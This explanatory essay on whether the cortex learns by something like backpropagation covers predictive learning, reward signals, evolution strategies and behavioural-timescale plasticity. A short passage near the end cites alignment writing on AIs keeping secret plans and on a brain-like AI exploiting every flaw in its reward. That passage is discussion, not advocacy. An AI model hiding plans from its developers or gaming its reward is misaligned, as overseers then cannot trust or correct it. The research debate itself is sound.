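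1. Many fairly weak connections from higher areas of the cortex drive the pulvinar. Together they produce a pattern of activity that amounts to a prediction of what comes next.
2. A few very strong connections from lower areas then fire a burst, as they do every 100 to 200 milliseconds. They impose a pattern that reflects what actually came.
3. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex the whole time, so the change from prediction to outcome spreads through the cortex along its two-way connections.
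4. Each synapse grows stronger if the activity around it rose between prediction and outcome, and weaker if it fell.

The error exists only as a rise or fall in neurons' ordinary activity, so no neuron has to calculate an error or fire at a negative rate.

A synapse still has to detect the rise. O'Reilly suggests that it compares a fast average of recent activity with a slow one. Suppose the fast average covers the last 100 milliseconds and the slow one the last 200. If the neurons on both sides of the synapse fire at 25 spikes a second during the prediction and 50 during the outcome, the fast average is 50 and the slow one 37.5, so the difference is +12.5 and the synapse strengthens. In the opposite order, the difference is −12.5 and it weakens. At a steady 50, both averages are 50 and the synapse doesn't change. Under a Hebbian rule, which strengthens synapses between neurons that are active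 together, it would strengthen most in this case, because activity is highest. O'Reilly thinks that two enzymes could supply the averages, with the one that strengthens synapses responding faster than the one that weakens them. He cites an experiment by Jang and colleagues (2026) whose results fit this pattern.

The theory handles negative errors well, but weight transport less well. An error that spreads backwards through two-way connections is accurate only if the connections are roughly as strong in one direction as in the other. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* criticizes some older learning rules for requiring symmetric feedback, which is essentially weight transport again. Feedback alignment suggests that a loose match might be enough, though it may not be enough for every kind of network.

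O'Reilly objects to models that represent errors explicitly. Many of them need separate neurons and pathways for errors and ordinary activity, and he sees no significant evidence that the cortex separates the two. This objection counts against classic predictive coding, a family of theories in which dedicated neurons signal the mismatch between prediction and input. It is much weaker against the model by Sacramento and colleagues, in which neurons carry their ordinary activity in the cell body and their errors in a dendrite.

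### Stored activity and longer delays

To use even a perfect error signal, a synapse needs a record of its earlier input. The change to w1 is the middle neuron's teaching signal times the input that produced the mistake. If that input has dropped from 1 to 0 by the time the signal arrives, and the synapse has kept no record of it, the product is zero and w1 doesn't change. A computer avoids this by storing every neuron's activity until the errors come back.

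This is not much of a problem over a fraction of a second. In the simulation with segregated dendrites, each neuron retains its plateau potentials for at most 60 milliseconds. In O'Reilly's model, the slow average preserves some of the prediction state after the outcome arrives. Lillicrap and colleagues also ran feedback alignment in a network with three hidden layers of 1,500 randomly firing units, where forward and feedback signals flowed simultaneously and without pauses. The network misclassified only 1.8% of digits.

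Learning is much harder over longer delays. Artificial networks that process sequences often learn by backpropagation through time, which treats each moment as another layer. To learn from a mistake that became apparent after ten seconds, a network with a 200-millisecond cycle would have to store 50 successive states and work through them in reverse. None of the mechanisms described so far would let a brain do that.

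The best available substitute for backpropagation through time is the eligibility trace, a short-lived mark at a recently active synapse that lets a later signal change it. O'Reilly describes how plateau potentials in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, create traces lasting several seconds. Recent experiments have found a similar mechanism in neurons that carry the cortex's output, and dopamine can also act on traces. But a trace records only that a synapse was active, whereas backpropagation through time would calculate how much that activity contributed to the result. O'Reilly adds that the source of the teaching signal for these cortical neurons is still unclear, and that this kind of learning in the hippocampus is generally transient.

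This weakness is more serious for value formation than for vision. The brain can correct a mistaken prediction about a moving ball almost at once, but the social consequences of an action can take hours. If the girl shares her sweets in the afternoon and her father praises her for it at supper, a trace that lasts several seconds will have faded by then. The praise could still change the right synapses if his words reminded her of the afternoon and reactivated those synapses. But much of the credit assignment would then depend on what she remembered and how she understood him, and only part of it on the precision of the cortex's moment-to-moment error signals.

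### How well the approximations scale

Handwritten digits are an easy test, so Bartunov and colleagues, who included Geoffrey Hinton, one of backpropagation's originators, tested whether the alternatives could learn ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Besides feedback alignment, they tested target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error. Learned feedback connections produce these targets by roughly inverting the forward computation. Given the desired output, they estimate what the activity of the layer below should have been.

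| Task | Method | Test error | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Feedback alignment (Lillicrap and colleagues) | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Dendritic errors (Sacramento and colleagues) | 1.96% | 1.53% |
| ImageNet | Feedback alignment (Bartunov and colleagues) | 93.08% | 71.43% |
| ImageNet | Best target propagation variant (Bartunov and colleagues) | 98.34% | 71.43% |

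Random guessing would be wrong 99.9% of the time on ImageNet, so target propagation had learned very little. Backpropagation's score looks poor because Bartunov and colleagues had ruled out using identical weights at every position in the image, a common engineering trick that real neurons could hardly copy. With the trick, backpropagation's error was 63.93%.

They called their results largely negative but warned against concluding that target propagation could never work on ImageNet. Engineers had spent years finding network designs and settings that suit backpropagation, but had not done the same for the alternatives. Four months later, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) took the opposite position in its title. By 2020, according to *Convergence and Alignment of Gradient Descent with Random Backpropagation Weights*, other researchers had used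 direct feedback alignment to train several modern kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

But the gap hasn't closed. Al Mubasher and Awad find in their survey that the largest systems still rely on backpropagation or close relatives of it. They report that training methods have hardly diversified, even as network designs have multiplied. Rules not designed to follow the gradient are at a much earlier stage. Scardecchia (2025), in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, presents one that learned a harder version of the handwritten digits, and leaves more demanding tests to future work.

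A brain-like method might fail in simulation only because the simulation lacks the brain's specialized circuits, many kinds of plasticity and long evolutionary history. Bartunov and colleagues accept this but think performance still matters, because people learn complex tasks that have little to do with their evolutionary past, so the brain must have some powerful general way of learning. A candidate that can't learn to recognize photographs is at best an incomplete account of it.

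### The argument from scaling

O'Reilly bases his case on the same consideration. He thinks a theory of the neocortex has to explain how its algorithm could produce human-level intelligence, how known circuits could run it, and how the chemistry of synapses could carry it out. He considers the first requirement the strongest constraint, and regards it as "essentially an open-and-shut case" in favour of backpropagation.

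1. The neocortex achieves human-level intelligence by learning from experience.
2. Backpropagation is the only learning algorithm known to scale that far.
3. Therefore the neocortex learns by something close to backpropagation.

The success of large language models is good evidence that backpropagation is sufficient for many impressive abilities, but it doesn't show that backpropagation is necessary for them. Concluding that the cortex approximates backpropagation requires something close to necessity. Other algorithms that nobody has found may work just as well. O'Reilly replies that researchers have searched so hard for a more powerful method that finding one now seems increasingly unlikely.

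The search for alternatives has favored backpropagation, though. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that mainstream AI chips are built for large, regular batches of arithmetic, which suit backpropagation, and usually handle sparse, local updates inefficiently. A learning rule that would do very well in billions of slow neurons working in parallel, the hardware on which brains evolved, might look hopeless on the computers researchers test it on. The lack of a rival to backpropagation at scale is therefore weaker evidence about brains than about what is practical on current computers.

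Sacramento and colleagues note that people can learn some things from a single example, while networks trained by backpropagation or its approximations need many, and call this an important open problem. O'Reilly attributes rapid learning to the hippocampus and to the traces in the cortex's output neurons, which build on what slower learning has already established. This division of labour is reasonable, but it weakens his first premise. If human intelligence depends on several kinds of learning, the slow kind in the cortex doesn't have to account for all of it, and so might not need to be as powerful as backpropagation.

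The argument does support a more modest conclusion, that a cortex able to learn difficult tasks probably sends fairly specific feedback to its neurons. Learning seems to suffer badly when no information about errors reaches the deeper layers. When Galloni and colleagues trained their network with a purely Hebbian rule and no feedback between layers, its neurons became selective, but many of them responded to much the same features, and the network classified images poorly. Backpropagation is one way to use such feedback, but there are others, including prospective configuration, in which neurons settle into new activity before their synapses change.

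O'Reilly's own theory faces a further problem, because the algorithm with the impressive record is exact backpropagation and he attributes only an approximation of it to the brain. An approximation can do much worse, as Bartunov and colleagues showed with methods that did well on handwritten digits but performed very poorly on ImageNet. O'Reilly asks whether working versions of any proposed learning mechanism have demonstrated the capacity for human-level intelligence, and he uses this test to rule out rival theories. His own theory does not yet pass it. Simulations of his model, in a system called Axon, have learned a range of tasks taken from the study of cognition, but he reports nothing on the scale of a large language model.

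## The view that reward is broadcast and teaches crudely

Even a cortex that predicted the world perfectly would need some way to treat one outcome as better than another. In many theories, a broadcast signal such as dopamine provides this. The signal reaches many synapses at once and carries a single number for how much better or worse things went than expected. Each synapse then changes according to that number and its own recent activity. This takes far less machinery than backpropagation, but the updates are much less accurate.

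### A number and a fading trace

The three-factor rule has a short formula:

change in weight = learning rate × reward prediction error × eligibility trace

The reward prediction error is the reward received, plus what the learner now expects, minus what it expected before. The eligibility trace is the synapse's record of its own recent activity. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018) describes it as a flag that is set when the neurons on both sides of a synapse are active together. The synapse's strength changes only if a third factor arrives while the flag is set. This factor is a chemical signal that can reflect surprise or attention as well as reward. Theorists treat it as a broadcast, although in practice no such chemical reaches every synapse. The idea dates to at least the 1960s.

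In *Synaptic motor adaptation* (2023), which applies the rule to controlling robots, the trace fades steadily and new activity adds to it. Suppose a trace in the girl's brain is 1 when she hands her brother half of the sweets, and it halves every second. Her mother praises her three seconds later, when the trace has fallen to 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a prediction error of 1, the synapse grows by 0.1 × 1 × 0.125 = 0.0125. A synapse that was active because she was looking at a red cup has the same trace, so it grows by the same amount, while a synapse that was inactive doesn't change.

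### How a smile comes to teach

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, calculates the prediction error from one moment to the next:

error = reward + γ × value of the new situation − value of the old situation

The value of a situation is the total reward the learner expects from then on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. A positive error raises the value of the old situation and a negative error lowers it.

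Suppose that whenever the girl shares, her brother smiles and then her mother praises her. Only the praise is rewarding in itself, with a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, let each value change by half the error, and let both values start at zero.

| Occasion | Error at the smile | Error at the praise | Value of sharing afterwards | Value of the smile afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
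| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| After many | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

The first time, only the praise produces an error. By the second, the smile predicts praise, so it also produces an error, before the mother has spoken. Eventually the girl fully expects the praise and learns nothing new from it. In simple animal experiments, the responses of dopamine neurons show a similar shift from the reward to whatever predicts it.

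In an actor-critic arrangement, the critic learns these values, the actor chooses what to do, and the same error trains both. A common proposal places the actor in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, and the critic in circuits that control dopamine. Suppose that on the second occasion the smile comes one second after the sharing. The actor's trace is still 0.5, so the link behind sharing grows by 0.1 × 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.0225. The praise comes two seconds later and adds only about 0.006, so most of the learning now happens at the smile.

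TD learning therefore eases the problem of delay but doesn't remove it. An early sign of reward can drive learning while the trace is fresh, but in its simplest form, TD learning moves value back only one step per repetition. If the praise comes at supper, four hours after the sharing, and each step lasts five seconds, value has to move back 2,880 steps. The girl would need years of such afternoons, unless longer traces or her memory of the afternoon let her skip most of the steps.

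### Right on average

*Simple statistical gradient-following algorithms for connectionist reinforcement learning* (1992) shows how a rule of this kind can follow the gradient without computing it. Its author, Ronald Williams, was one of the three researchers who published backpropagation in 1986.

His method needs a learner whose behaviour varies at random. Suppose a single neuron makes the girl share with a probability of 0.3, and she gets a reward of 1 for sharing and 0 otherwise. The neuron's trace is its output (1 if she shares, 0 if she doesn't) minus that probability, so it is 0.7 when she shares and −0.3 when she doesn't. The weight changes by the trace times the reward, so it rises by 0.7 on 30% of occasions and stays the same on the rest, an average rise of 0.21. For a neuron with the usual S-shaped response, this is exactly the rate at which her expected reward rises with the weight.

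Replacing the reward with the prediction error leaves that average unchanged. The expected reward is 0.3, so the error is 0.7 when she shares and −0.3 when she doesn't. The changes become 0.49 and 0.09, which still average 0.21, but their variance falls by about two thirds. This is one reason to have a critic, since good predictions make the changes to the actor less noisy.

The same reasoning works if the random variation is in the weights. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general result. If you add random noise to the weights on each trial and multiply that noise by the resulting score, the average of these products over many trials is proportional to the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the score.

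In the two-connection chain, steepest descent was in the direction (2, 0.5). Suppose each weight rises or falls by 0.01 at random. For changes this small, the fall in the loss is almost exactly 2 times the change in w1 plus 0.5 times the change in w2. The suggested update for each weight is the fall in the loss times that weight's change, divided by 0.01² to keep the numbers readable.

| Change to (w1, w2) | Fall in the loss | Suggested update |
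|---|---|---|
| (+0.01, +0.01) | 0.025 | (2.5, 2.5) |
| (+0.01, −0.01) | 0.015 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| (−0.01, +0.01) | −0.015 | (1.5, −1.5) |
| (−0.01, −0.01) | −0.025 | (2.5, 2.5) |

None of the four suggestions is right, and two would lower w2 when it should rise. But their average, (2, 0.5), is exactly the direction of steepest descent.

### How the noise grows

The cosine with steepest descent is 0.86 for two of these updates and 0.51 for the other two. Their squares, 0.735 and 0.265, average 0.5, which is 1/N for N = 2 weights. The expected squared cosine of a random direction is 1/N for any number of weights. This is because the squared cosines between a direction and N perpendicular axes, one of which can be steepest descent, always add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same expected value. A typical cosine is therefore about 1 divided by the square root of N, which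 is 0.1 for 100 weights and 0.001 for a million.

Averaging an update over more trials brings it closer to the direction of the gradient. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the averaged update into a useful part along the gradient and an irrelevant part at right angles to it. The useful part stays the same size as trials are added, while the irrelevant part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. After K trials, the squared cosine of the angle between the update and the gradient is roughly K/(K + N).

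| Weights varied (N) | Trials averaged (K) | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.7 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| 1 million | 1 million | 0.7 |
| 100 trillion | 600 million | 0.002 |

The last row describes a human brain, which has on the order of 10¹⁴ synapses. Twenty years contain roughly 6 × 10⁸ seconds. If the brain varied every synapse at once, received a reward signal every second for twenty years, and combined all the signals into one update, that update would still be more than 89.8° away from steepest descent. Reaching a cosine of 0.1 would take about 32,000 years.

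This is a strong argument against the theory that the brain tries random changes to all its synapses and evaluates them together using a single number. It is much weaker against broadcast reward in general, because a brain could vary something other than its synapses, and most directions of change may not matter.

### Varying neurons instead of synapses

A brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, so it can reduce the noise by varying the activity of neurons, a method called node perturbation, as Marblestone and colleagues noted. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024) describes a rule that multiplies the change in the loss by the noise added to the neuron and by the synapse's input, then moves the weight in the opposite direction. In the chain, adding 0.01 to the middle neuron's activity lowers the loss by 0.0198. Dividing that by the added 0.01 gives 1.98, close to the 2 that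 backpropagation would send. If that neuron had a thousand incoming synapses, one trial would be enough to update them all, because each synapse could multiply 1.98 by its own input.

*Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (2025) finds that the time needed to estimate a gradient grows with the number of weights when the weights are varied, and with the number of neurons when the neurons are varied. Varying the brain's 86 billion neurons instead of its 100 trillion synapses, over the same twenty years of one-second trials, would give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.08 to the true gradient. That is more than thirty times better, but still a poor guide to the gradient.

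Even this figure is generous, because it counts every second as another attempt at the same problem. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) points out that some noise comes from learning from one example at a time. Node perturbation doesn't reduce that noise, and a child encounters many unrelated examples in a day. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022) cites a 2003 analysis in which node perturbation learned faster than weight perturbation, and backpropagation learned faster than either. Node perturbation's advantage over weight perturbation may depend on the task. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (2026) cites work in which weight perturbation often did as well or better on tasks that extend over time.

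### Large models trained without backpropagation

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that random variation can at least fine-tune a language model with billions of weights, even though the noise calculation suggests it could never train one that large. Fine-tuning adapts a model that has already had most of its training. The method, an evolution strategy, makes slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one, and shifts the original's weights by an average of the alterations that favors those that scored well. It used only 30 copies per step, where earlier work on far smaller models had used thousands.

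In one test, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion weights improved from 10.0% correct to 60.5%, while the best of the standard reinforcement learning methods, which use backpropagation, reached 32.5%. A model with 7 billion weights improved from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best standard method.

With 7 billion weights and 30 trials, the formula gives a cosine of about 0.00007. Dailey and colleagues, who work on the same method, calculate that the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. The model still improves because irrelevant movement does harm only where the score curves downwards, and large trained models tolerate a lot of random change. Averaging 30 trials reduces the irrelevant movement enough that the remaining harm is smaller than the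 gain.

They also found that, partway through training on small Sudoku puzzles, all 30 altered copies were worse than the original, yet the update built from them made the original better. Random alterations to billions of weights all have nearly the same length, so they do nearly the same general damage. Suppose the original solves 80% of the puzzles and the copies solve between 68% and 72%. The method compares each copy with the average copy, which cancels the shared damage and leaves a small difference between better and worse directions. A reward prediction error similarly subtracts the reward the learner expected from the reward it received.

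So the number of directions that affect the score may be what matters, rather than the number of weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that fine-tuning common models in a very small set of directions can work about as well as adjusting every weight. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a later case in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks through changes to just 13 parameters. If only a thousand directions mattered to the girl's sense of fairness, and changes in the others did no harm, a thousand trials could give a cosine of 0.7 within those directions.

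*Hyper-ES* (2026) disputes that the irrelevant movement is harmless, arguing that it accumulates from step to step and makes plain evolution strategies ineffective and unstable at this scale. It proposes searching a small space built from directions that already reduce the loss, but something has to find those directions first.

The number of trials needed also depends on what the score measures. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, compare training that often needed about 30 trials per step with training that needed only one, and attribute most of the difference to how each method defines and rescales the reward. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, two copies can easily get the same score, and comparing them then provides no information, but a graded score separates them. This favours the brain a little, since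 a prediction error can be large or small as well as positive or negative.

Most of these successes start from a model that backpropagation has already trained. Training from scratch is possible but takes a lot of computation. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model this way, using up to 1,048,576 altered copies per step. It predicted text slightly better than a model of a different design trained by simple backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but it used about 180 times as much computing time. With only two copies per step, it did much worse.

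A child's values also develop in a brain that has already learned a great deal by other means. At four, the girl could already count and knew what her parents wanted. If her values came from small adjustments to that knowledge, a crude signal might have been enough. But another, probably more precise, kind of learning would have had to supply the knowledge, so the question of how the cortex learns remains.

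A brain also can't try many different alterations from the same starting weights, as these programs do with their copies. In the Sudoku experiment, 30 versions of the model started from identical weights and tried the same 800 puzzles, and this happened 500 times, for a total of 12 million attempts. To make that many, a person would need to attempt a puzzle every 53 seconds for twenty years without sleeping. Fewer attempts might have been enough, because Dailey and colleagues deliberately made the set of puzzles large.

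### A single reward with specific traces

Reinforcement learning in AI uses a scalar reward too. People sometimes conclude that a scalar dopamine signal must be just as powerful, while others argue that a scalar signal can only teach crudely. Both conclusions overlook the trace, the other factor in the formula. In AI, a typical rule for the actor is:

change in weight = learning rate × how much better the action turned out than expected × effect of the weight on the (log) probability of that action

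The middle term is one number for the whole network, while the last term has a separate value for each weight, computed by backpropagation. The last term has the same role as the eligibility trace but contains much more information than a record of recent activity.

Suppose the chain's output now stands for the girl's tendency to share, and she happens to share more than usual and earns unexpected praise. The weights should then change so as to raise the output. Backpropagation finds that the output rises at a rate of 2 with w1 and 0.5 with w2, so those are the eligibilities. A simple trace multiplies the activity on either side of each synapse, which gives 0.5 for both. Both rules use the same praise, and with these weights both make changes in roughly the right direction. But if w2 had been −2, backpropagation would give w1 an eligibility of −2, while the simple trace would still give 0.5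 and strengthen a connection that now reduces sharing.

| What multiplies the scalar reward signal | How specific the update is |
|---|---|
| The synapse's own recent activity | Selects active synapses, whether or not they helped |
| Random variation in a weight or neuron | Follows the gradient on average, with a lot of noise |
| Feedback from the chosen action to each neuron | Can come close to the gradient if the feedback is accurate |
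| Backpropagation's effect of each weight on the action | Follows the gradient exactly for that action |

A brain might combine dopamine with feedback from the chosen action. When the girl decides to share, signals from the circuits behind the decision could travel through her cortex and mark the neurons that contributed to it, perhaps through their apical dendrites. Dopamine would arrive later and turn the marks into lasting changes, or reverse them if the outcome was bad. *Synaptic motor adaptation* notes that theorists have used three-factor rules to describe approximations to backpropagation through time. A three-factor rule could therefore be crude or precise, even if dopamine is a scalar.

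Yamada, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusing Blame*, tested a coarse version of this arrangement in software. They took Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, and replaced backpropagation through its hidden layers with a rule called Error Diffusion. PPO still calculates an error for each output of the network. If there are eight outputs, Error Diffusion divides the hidden neurons into eight groups and sends each group the error for one output. Each synapse's update is that error multiplied by the synapse's input and its neuron's local responsiveness, without using the weights of later layers. The critic, a separate network that predicts reward, has only one output, so all its hidden neurons receive the same error.

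In one version they also fixed which connections excite and which inhibit, so training could change a connection's strength but never its sign. They did this to model Dale's principle, that a real neuron releases the same chemical messenger at all of its synapses. HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid are simulated bodies that have to learn to move, and Craftax is an open-ended exploration game. The scores are averages over five runs.

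| Task | Error Diffusion with fixed signs | Error Diffusion without fixed signs | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,494 | 3,498 | 3,520 |
| Ant | 6,891 | 7,616 | 6,740 |
| Humanoid | 6,670 | 9,804 | 8,478 |
| Craftax | 20.9 | 23.0 | 27.0 |

Error Diffusion performed about as well as backpropagation on HalfCheetah and Ant, and the version with fixed signs beat an evolution strategy on both. The scores varied a lot between runs, so the differences on Ant mean little. On Craftax, both versions did worse than backpropagation. Yamada and colleagues suggest that the coarse routing may be inadequate when a task needs precise credit over time.

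This is good evidence that teaching signals for groups of neurons can support useful reinforcement learning. It doesn't show that a broadcast reward alone would be enough, because PPO first computes an error for each output, meaning how that output should change, and then passes those errors to the hidden neurons. A brain that learned this way would need some mechanism for computing the errors of its own outputs.

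### Is TD learning a cruder tool?

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes guesses that TD learning is the main process that edits human desires, and he calls it "a much cruder tool than gradient descent". He thinks this limits how reward can reshape a person's motives. He suggests this may explain why a person can keep a secret desire for years, whereas Pope and Belrose expect gradient descent to remove an AI's secret plans.

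In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes says that a brain constantly runs two learning algorithms. One learns about the world from the senses and finds good plans. The other, TD learning or something similar, updates desires from reward. When someone tells him that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, he updates his picture of the world but not his desires. When he tries a new activity and enjoys it, he comes to want to do it again.

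TD learning defines an error, and gradient descent changes weights to reduce an error, so the two are not simple alternatives. AI systems routinely combine them by using backpropagation to train a deep critic on TD errors. Whether TD learning is crude in a brain depends on the network that receives the error.

Suppose the brain's critic is shallow and adds up weighted inputs from the cortex. One input might be active when the girl thinks of her brother's disappointment, and its weight would determine how bad that thought feels. The gradient for this weight depends only on the activity of its input, which is available at the synapse. A single broadcast error then gives exactly the change that gradient descent would make if it treated the next prediction as a fixed target. This requires no weight transport or random trials.

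Such a critic would still be "cruder" than backpropagation, in the most defensible sense of the word, because it could change less of the brain. It could make the thought of her brother's disappointment more unpleasant, but it couldn't alter how the cortex forms that thought. It also couldn't take apart the circuits that let her plan to keep the sweets, though it could make the plan less attractive whenever she considered it. Backpropagation through the whole network could change all of these if they contributed to the error.

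Byrnes would be right if reward mainly trained shallow circuits of this kind and left the planning circuits of the cortex to learn from prediction. He would be wrong if those planning circuits also received reward errors specific to each neuron, as they could if dopamine worked together with cortical feedback. An experiment could in principle test this by comparing two cortical neurons that were equally active before a rewarded choice, one of which promoted the choice while the other opposed it. A broadcast with simple activity traces should strengthen the inputs to both neurons, whereas specific feedback should strengthen the inputs to the first and weaken the inputs to the second. Even precise TD learning isn't the main process that shapes desires if people acquire most of them without reward, by inheritance or imitation.

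A crude learning signal can still shape desires thoroughly if learning never stops. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes worries that TD learning would eventually fit a brain-like AI's desires to its reward so closely that the AI would exploit every flaw in the reward. He thinks people partly escape this because some of their learning pauses. On his theory, the circuits behind compassion learn to recognize other people, but their learning rate is zero unless someone is physically present. The girl could learn about disappointment from her brother's face, and thinking about him while he was away wouldn't undo what she learned. The learning rate in the three-factor formula would then depend on the situation, so the brain could control when a motive changes even if the signal that changes it is only one number.

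## The view that the brain learns by other rules

Some neuroscientists would not judge a learning rule by how closely it follows the gradient, as the theories so far do, because brains do better than backpropagation at several things that matter to an animal. A network trained by backpropagation needs far more exposures to learn something than a brain does, and new learning often destroys old learning, a problem engineers call catastrophic interference. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) cite both failures in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, where they ask whether backpropagation should be the main model of learning in the brain. Theorists have proposed many rival rules, but Bredenberg and Savin caution that experiments have confirmed relatively little of the recent theory.

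### Hebbian rules

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed the oldest alternative to backpropagation, which is that a connection grows stronger when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire. A later version, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, depends on the order of the spikes. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after.

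The simplest Hebbian rule strengthens a synapse by the product of the activity on its two sides, so both weights in the two-connection chain rise equally. With a target of 2, this is a good update, with a cosine of 0.86 to steepest descent. With a target of 0, both weights should fall, but the rule would still raise them, giving a cosine of −0.86. Because the rule doesn't use the target, it can improve performance on this task only by chance.

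Hebbian learning can still be useful for other purposes. Marblestone and colleagues note that some forms find the principal components of a neuron's input, meaning the few combinations of signals that vary most. This minimizes the error in reconstructing the input from a short summary. Models of this type can also reproduce how neurons in the visual cortex come to respond most strongly to one eye, or to lines at one angle. But Marblestone and colleagues doubt that such local processes can account for how well the brain learns. O'Reilly sees no reason to think that Hebbian learning could train a deep network at all.

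The experimental support is also weaker than it once looked. Madar, Milstein and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity*, report that spike-timing plasticity needs many pairings of spikes to have a robust effect and that its standard protocols have no effect at natural levels of calcium unless the second neuron fires in bursts. O'Reilly adds that the classic experiments used isolated pairs of spikes and that their results don't carry over to realistic activity. The experiment by Jang and colleagues counts against the simplest Hebbian rule, because steady firing at 50 spikes a second left the synapse's strength unchanged.

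### Changes that span seconds

Spike timing also works over milliseconds, whereas the consequences of an action usually take at least a few seconds to appear. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) recounts how Jeffrey Magee and his students accidentally discovered a form of plasticity that covers such delays. They were recording from the dendrites of rodents running on a track to study place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. Katie Bittner noticed that a silent cell could become a place cell after a single plateau potential in its dendrites. In 2017 Magee named the process behavioural timescale synaptic plasticity, or BTSP.

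The plateau spreads a signal through much of the neuron, and each synapse changes according to how much the signal overlaps with its eligibility trace. The receiving neuron doesn't need to fire when the input arrives, which is the main difference from Hebb's proposal. Anant Jain, who studies the process, told Quanta Magazine that he still isn't sure it counts as non-Hebbian, since Hebb never specified a timescale of milliseconds.

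| | Spike-timing plasticity | BTSP |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Spikes in both neurons | A plateau potential in the receiving neuron |
| Time window | Milliseconds | About 5 seconds on either side |
| Repetitions | Many | One or a few |
| Largest strengthening | 1 unit | 8 to 16 units |

The figures for BTSP come from Madar and colleagues, who estimated its strength by fitting computer models to recordings. Quanta Magazine gives a longer window, six to eight seconds.

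Running speed provided a good test of the window's length. If a plateau changes every synapse that was active within a total of five seconds, a mouse running at 10 centimetres a second should get a place field (the stretch of track where the cell fires) about 50 centimetres wide. At 30 centimetres a second, the field should be about 150 centimetres wide. A window of 50 milliseconds would cover only 0.5 and 1.5 centimetres at those speeds. In the recordings, faster running produced wider fields, as expected with the longer window.

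In slices of mouse hippocampus, five pairings of an input with a simultaneous plateau potential roughly tripled the synapse's strength. The effect halved for about every 0.9 seconds that the input preceded the plateau, and for about every half second that it followed. So an input that arrived three seconds before praise could still strengthen its synapse slightly, if the praise triggered a plateau in the neuron that received it.

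BTSP can also weaken synapses. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that plateaus strengthen weak inputs and weaken strong ones, so a plateau in a new place can create a new place field and shrink the old one.

BTSP is a much stronger challenge to Hebbian learning than to backpropagation. It explains how a synapse can change quickly after a delay, but not what determines which neurons should have a plateau. In the hippocampus, plateaus tend to occur when input about the current situation coincides with input from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area. The entorhinal input might carry a target for learning, but Madar and colleagues say it is unclear how this input selects the right few neurons. One proposed answer is the dendritic target propagation of Galloni and colleagues, which approximates backpropagation, so BTSP and backpropagation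 may be compatible.

Behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity (BTSP) differs from ordinary gradient descent mainly in taking larger steps. Its changes reach their limit after a few events. This suits remembering a single experience but makes it hard to extract regularities from thousands. Madar and colleagues suggest that slower forms of plasticity extract those regularities.

If BTSP also shapes values, one humiliating afternoon might change a child more than a hundred mild scoldings. But almost all the evidence for BTSP comes from place cells, and remembering where something good happened is different from coming to want it. No experiment has tested whether BTSP is responsible for one-shot memories. Some neurons in the amygdala and striatum, which are important for fear and reward, also produce plateaus, but it isn't known whether BTSP changes their synapses.

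### Neurons that settle first

Song and colleagues propose a more direct alternative to backpropagation, which they call prospective configuration. Neurons first settle into the activity that would have given the right answer, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely next time. In backpropagation, synapses change first and new patterns of activity follow.

Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

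Suppose the sight of the river has a strength of 1 and excites a middle neuron, which excites one neuron for sound and another for smell. All three weights are 1, so the bear predicts 1 for both, but the outcome is 0 for sound and 1 for smell. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation lowers the sound weight to 0.9. It also lowers the weight between the river and the middle neuron to 0.9, because that connection contributed to the mistake. At the next river, the predicted sound falls to 0.81, but the predicted smell also falls to 0.9, although the smell prediction had been correct.

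Prospective configuration handles the same event in three steps.

1. The outcomes hold the sound neuron at 0 and the smell neuron at 1. The middle neuron settles at the activity with the smallest total squared mismatch. The river and the smell both call for 1 and the sound calls for 0, so it settles at their average, 2/3.
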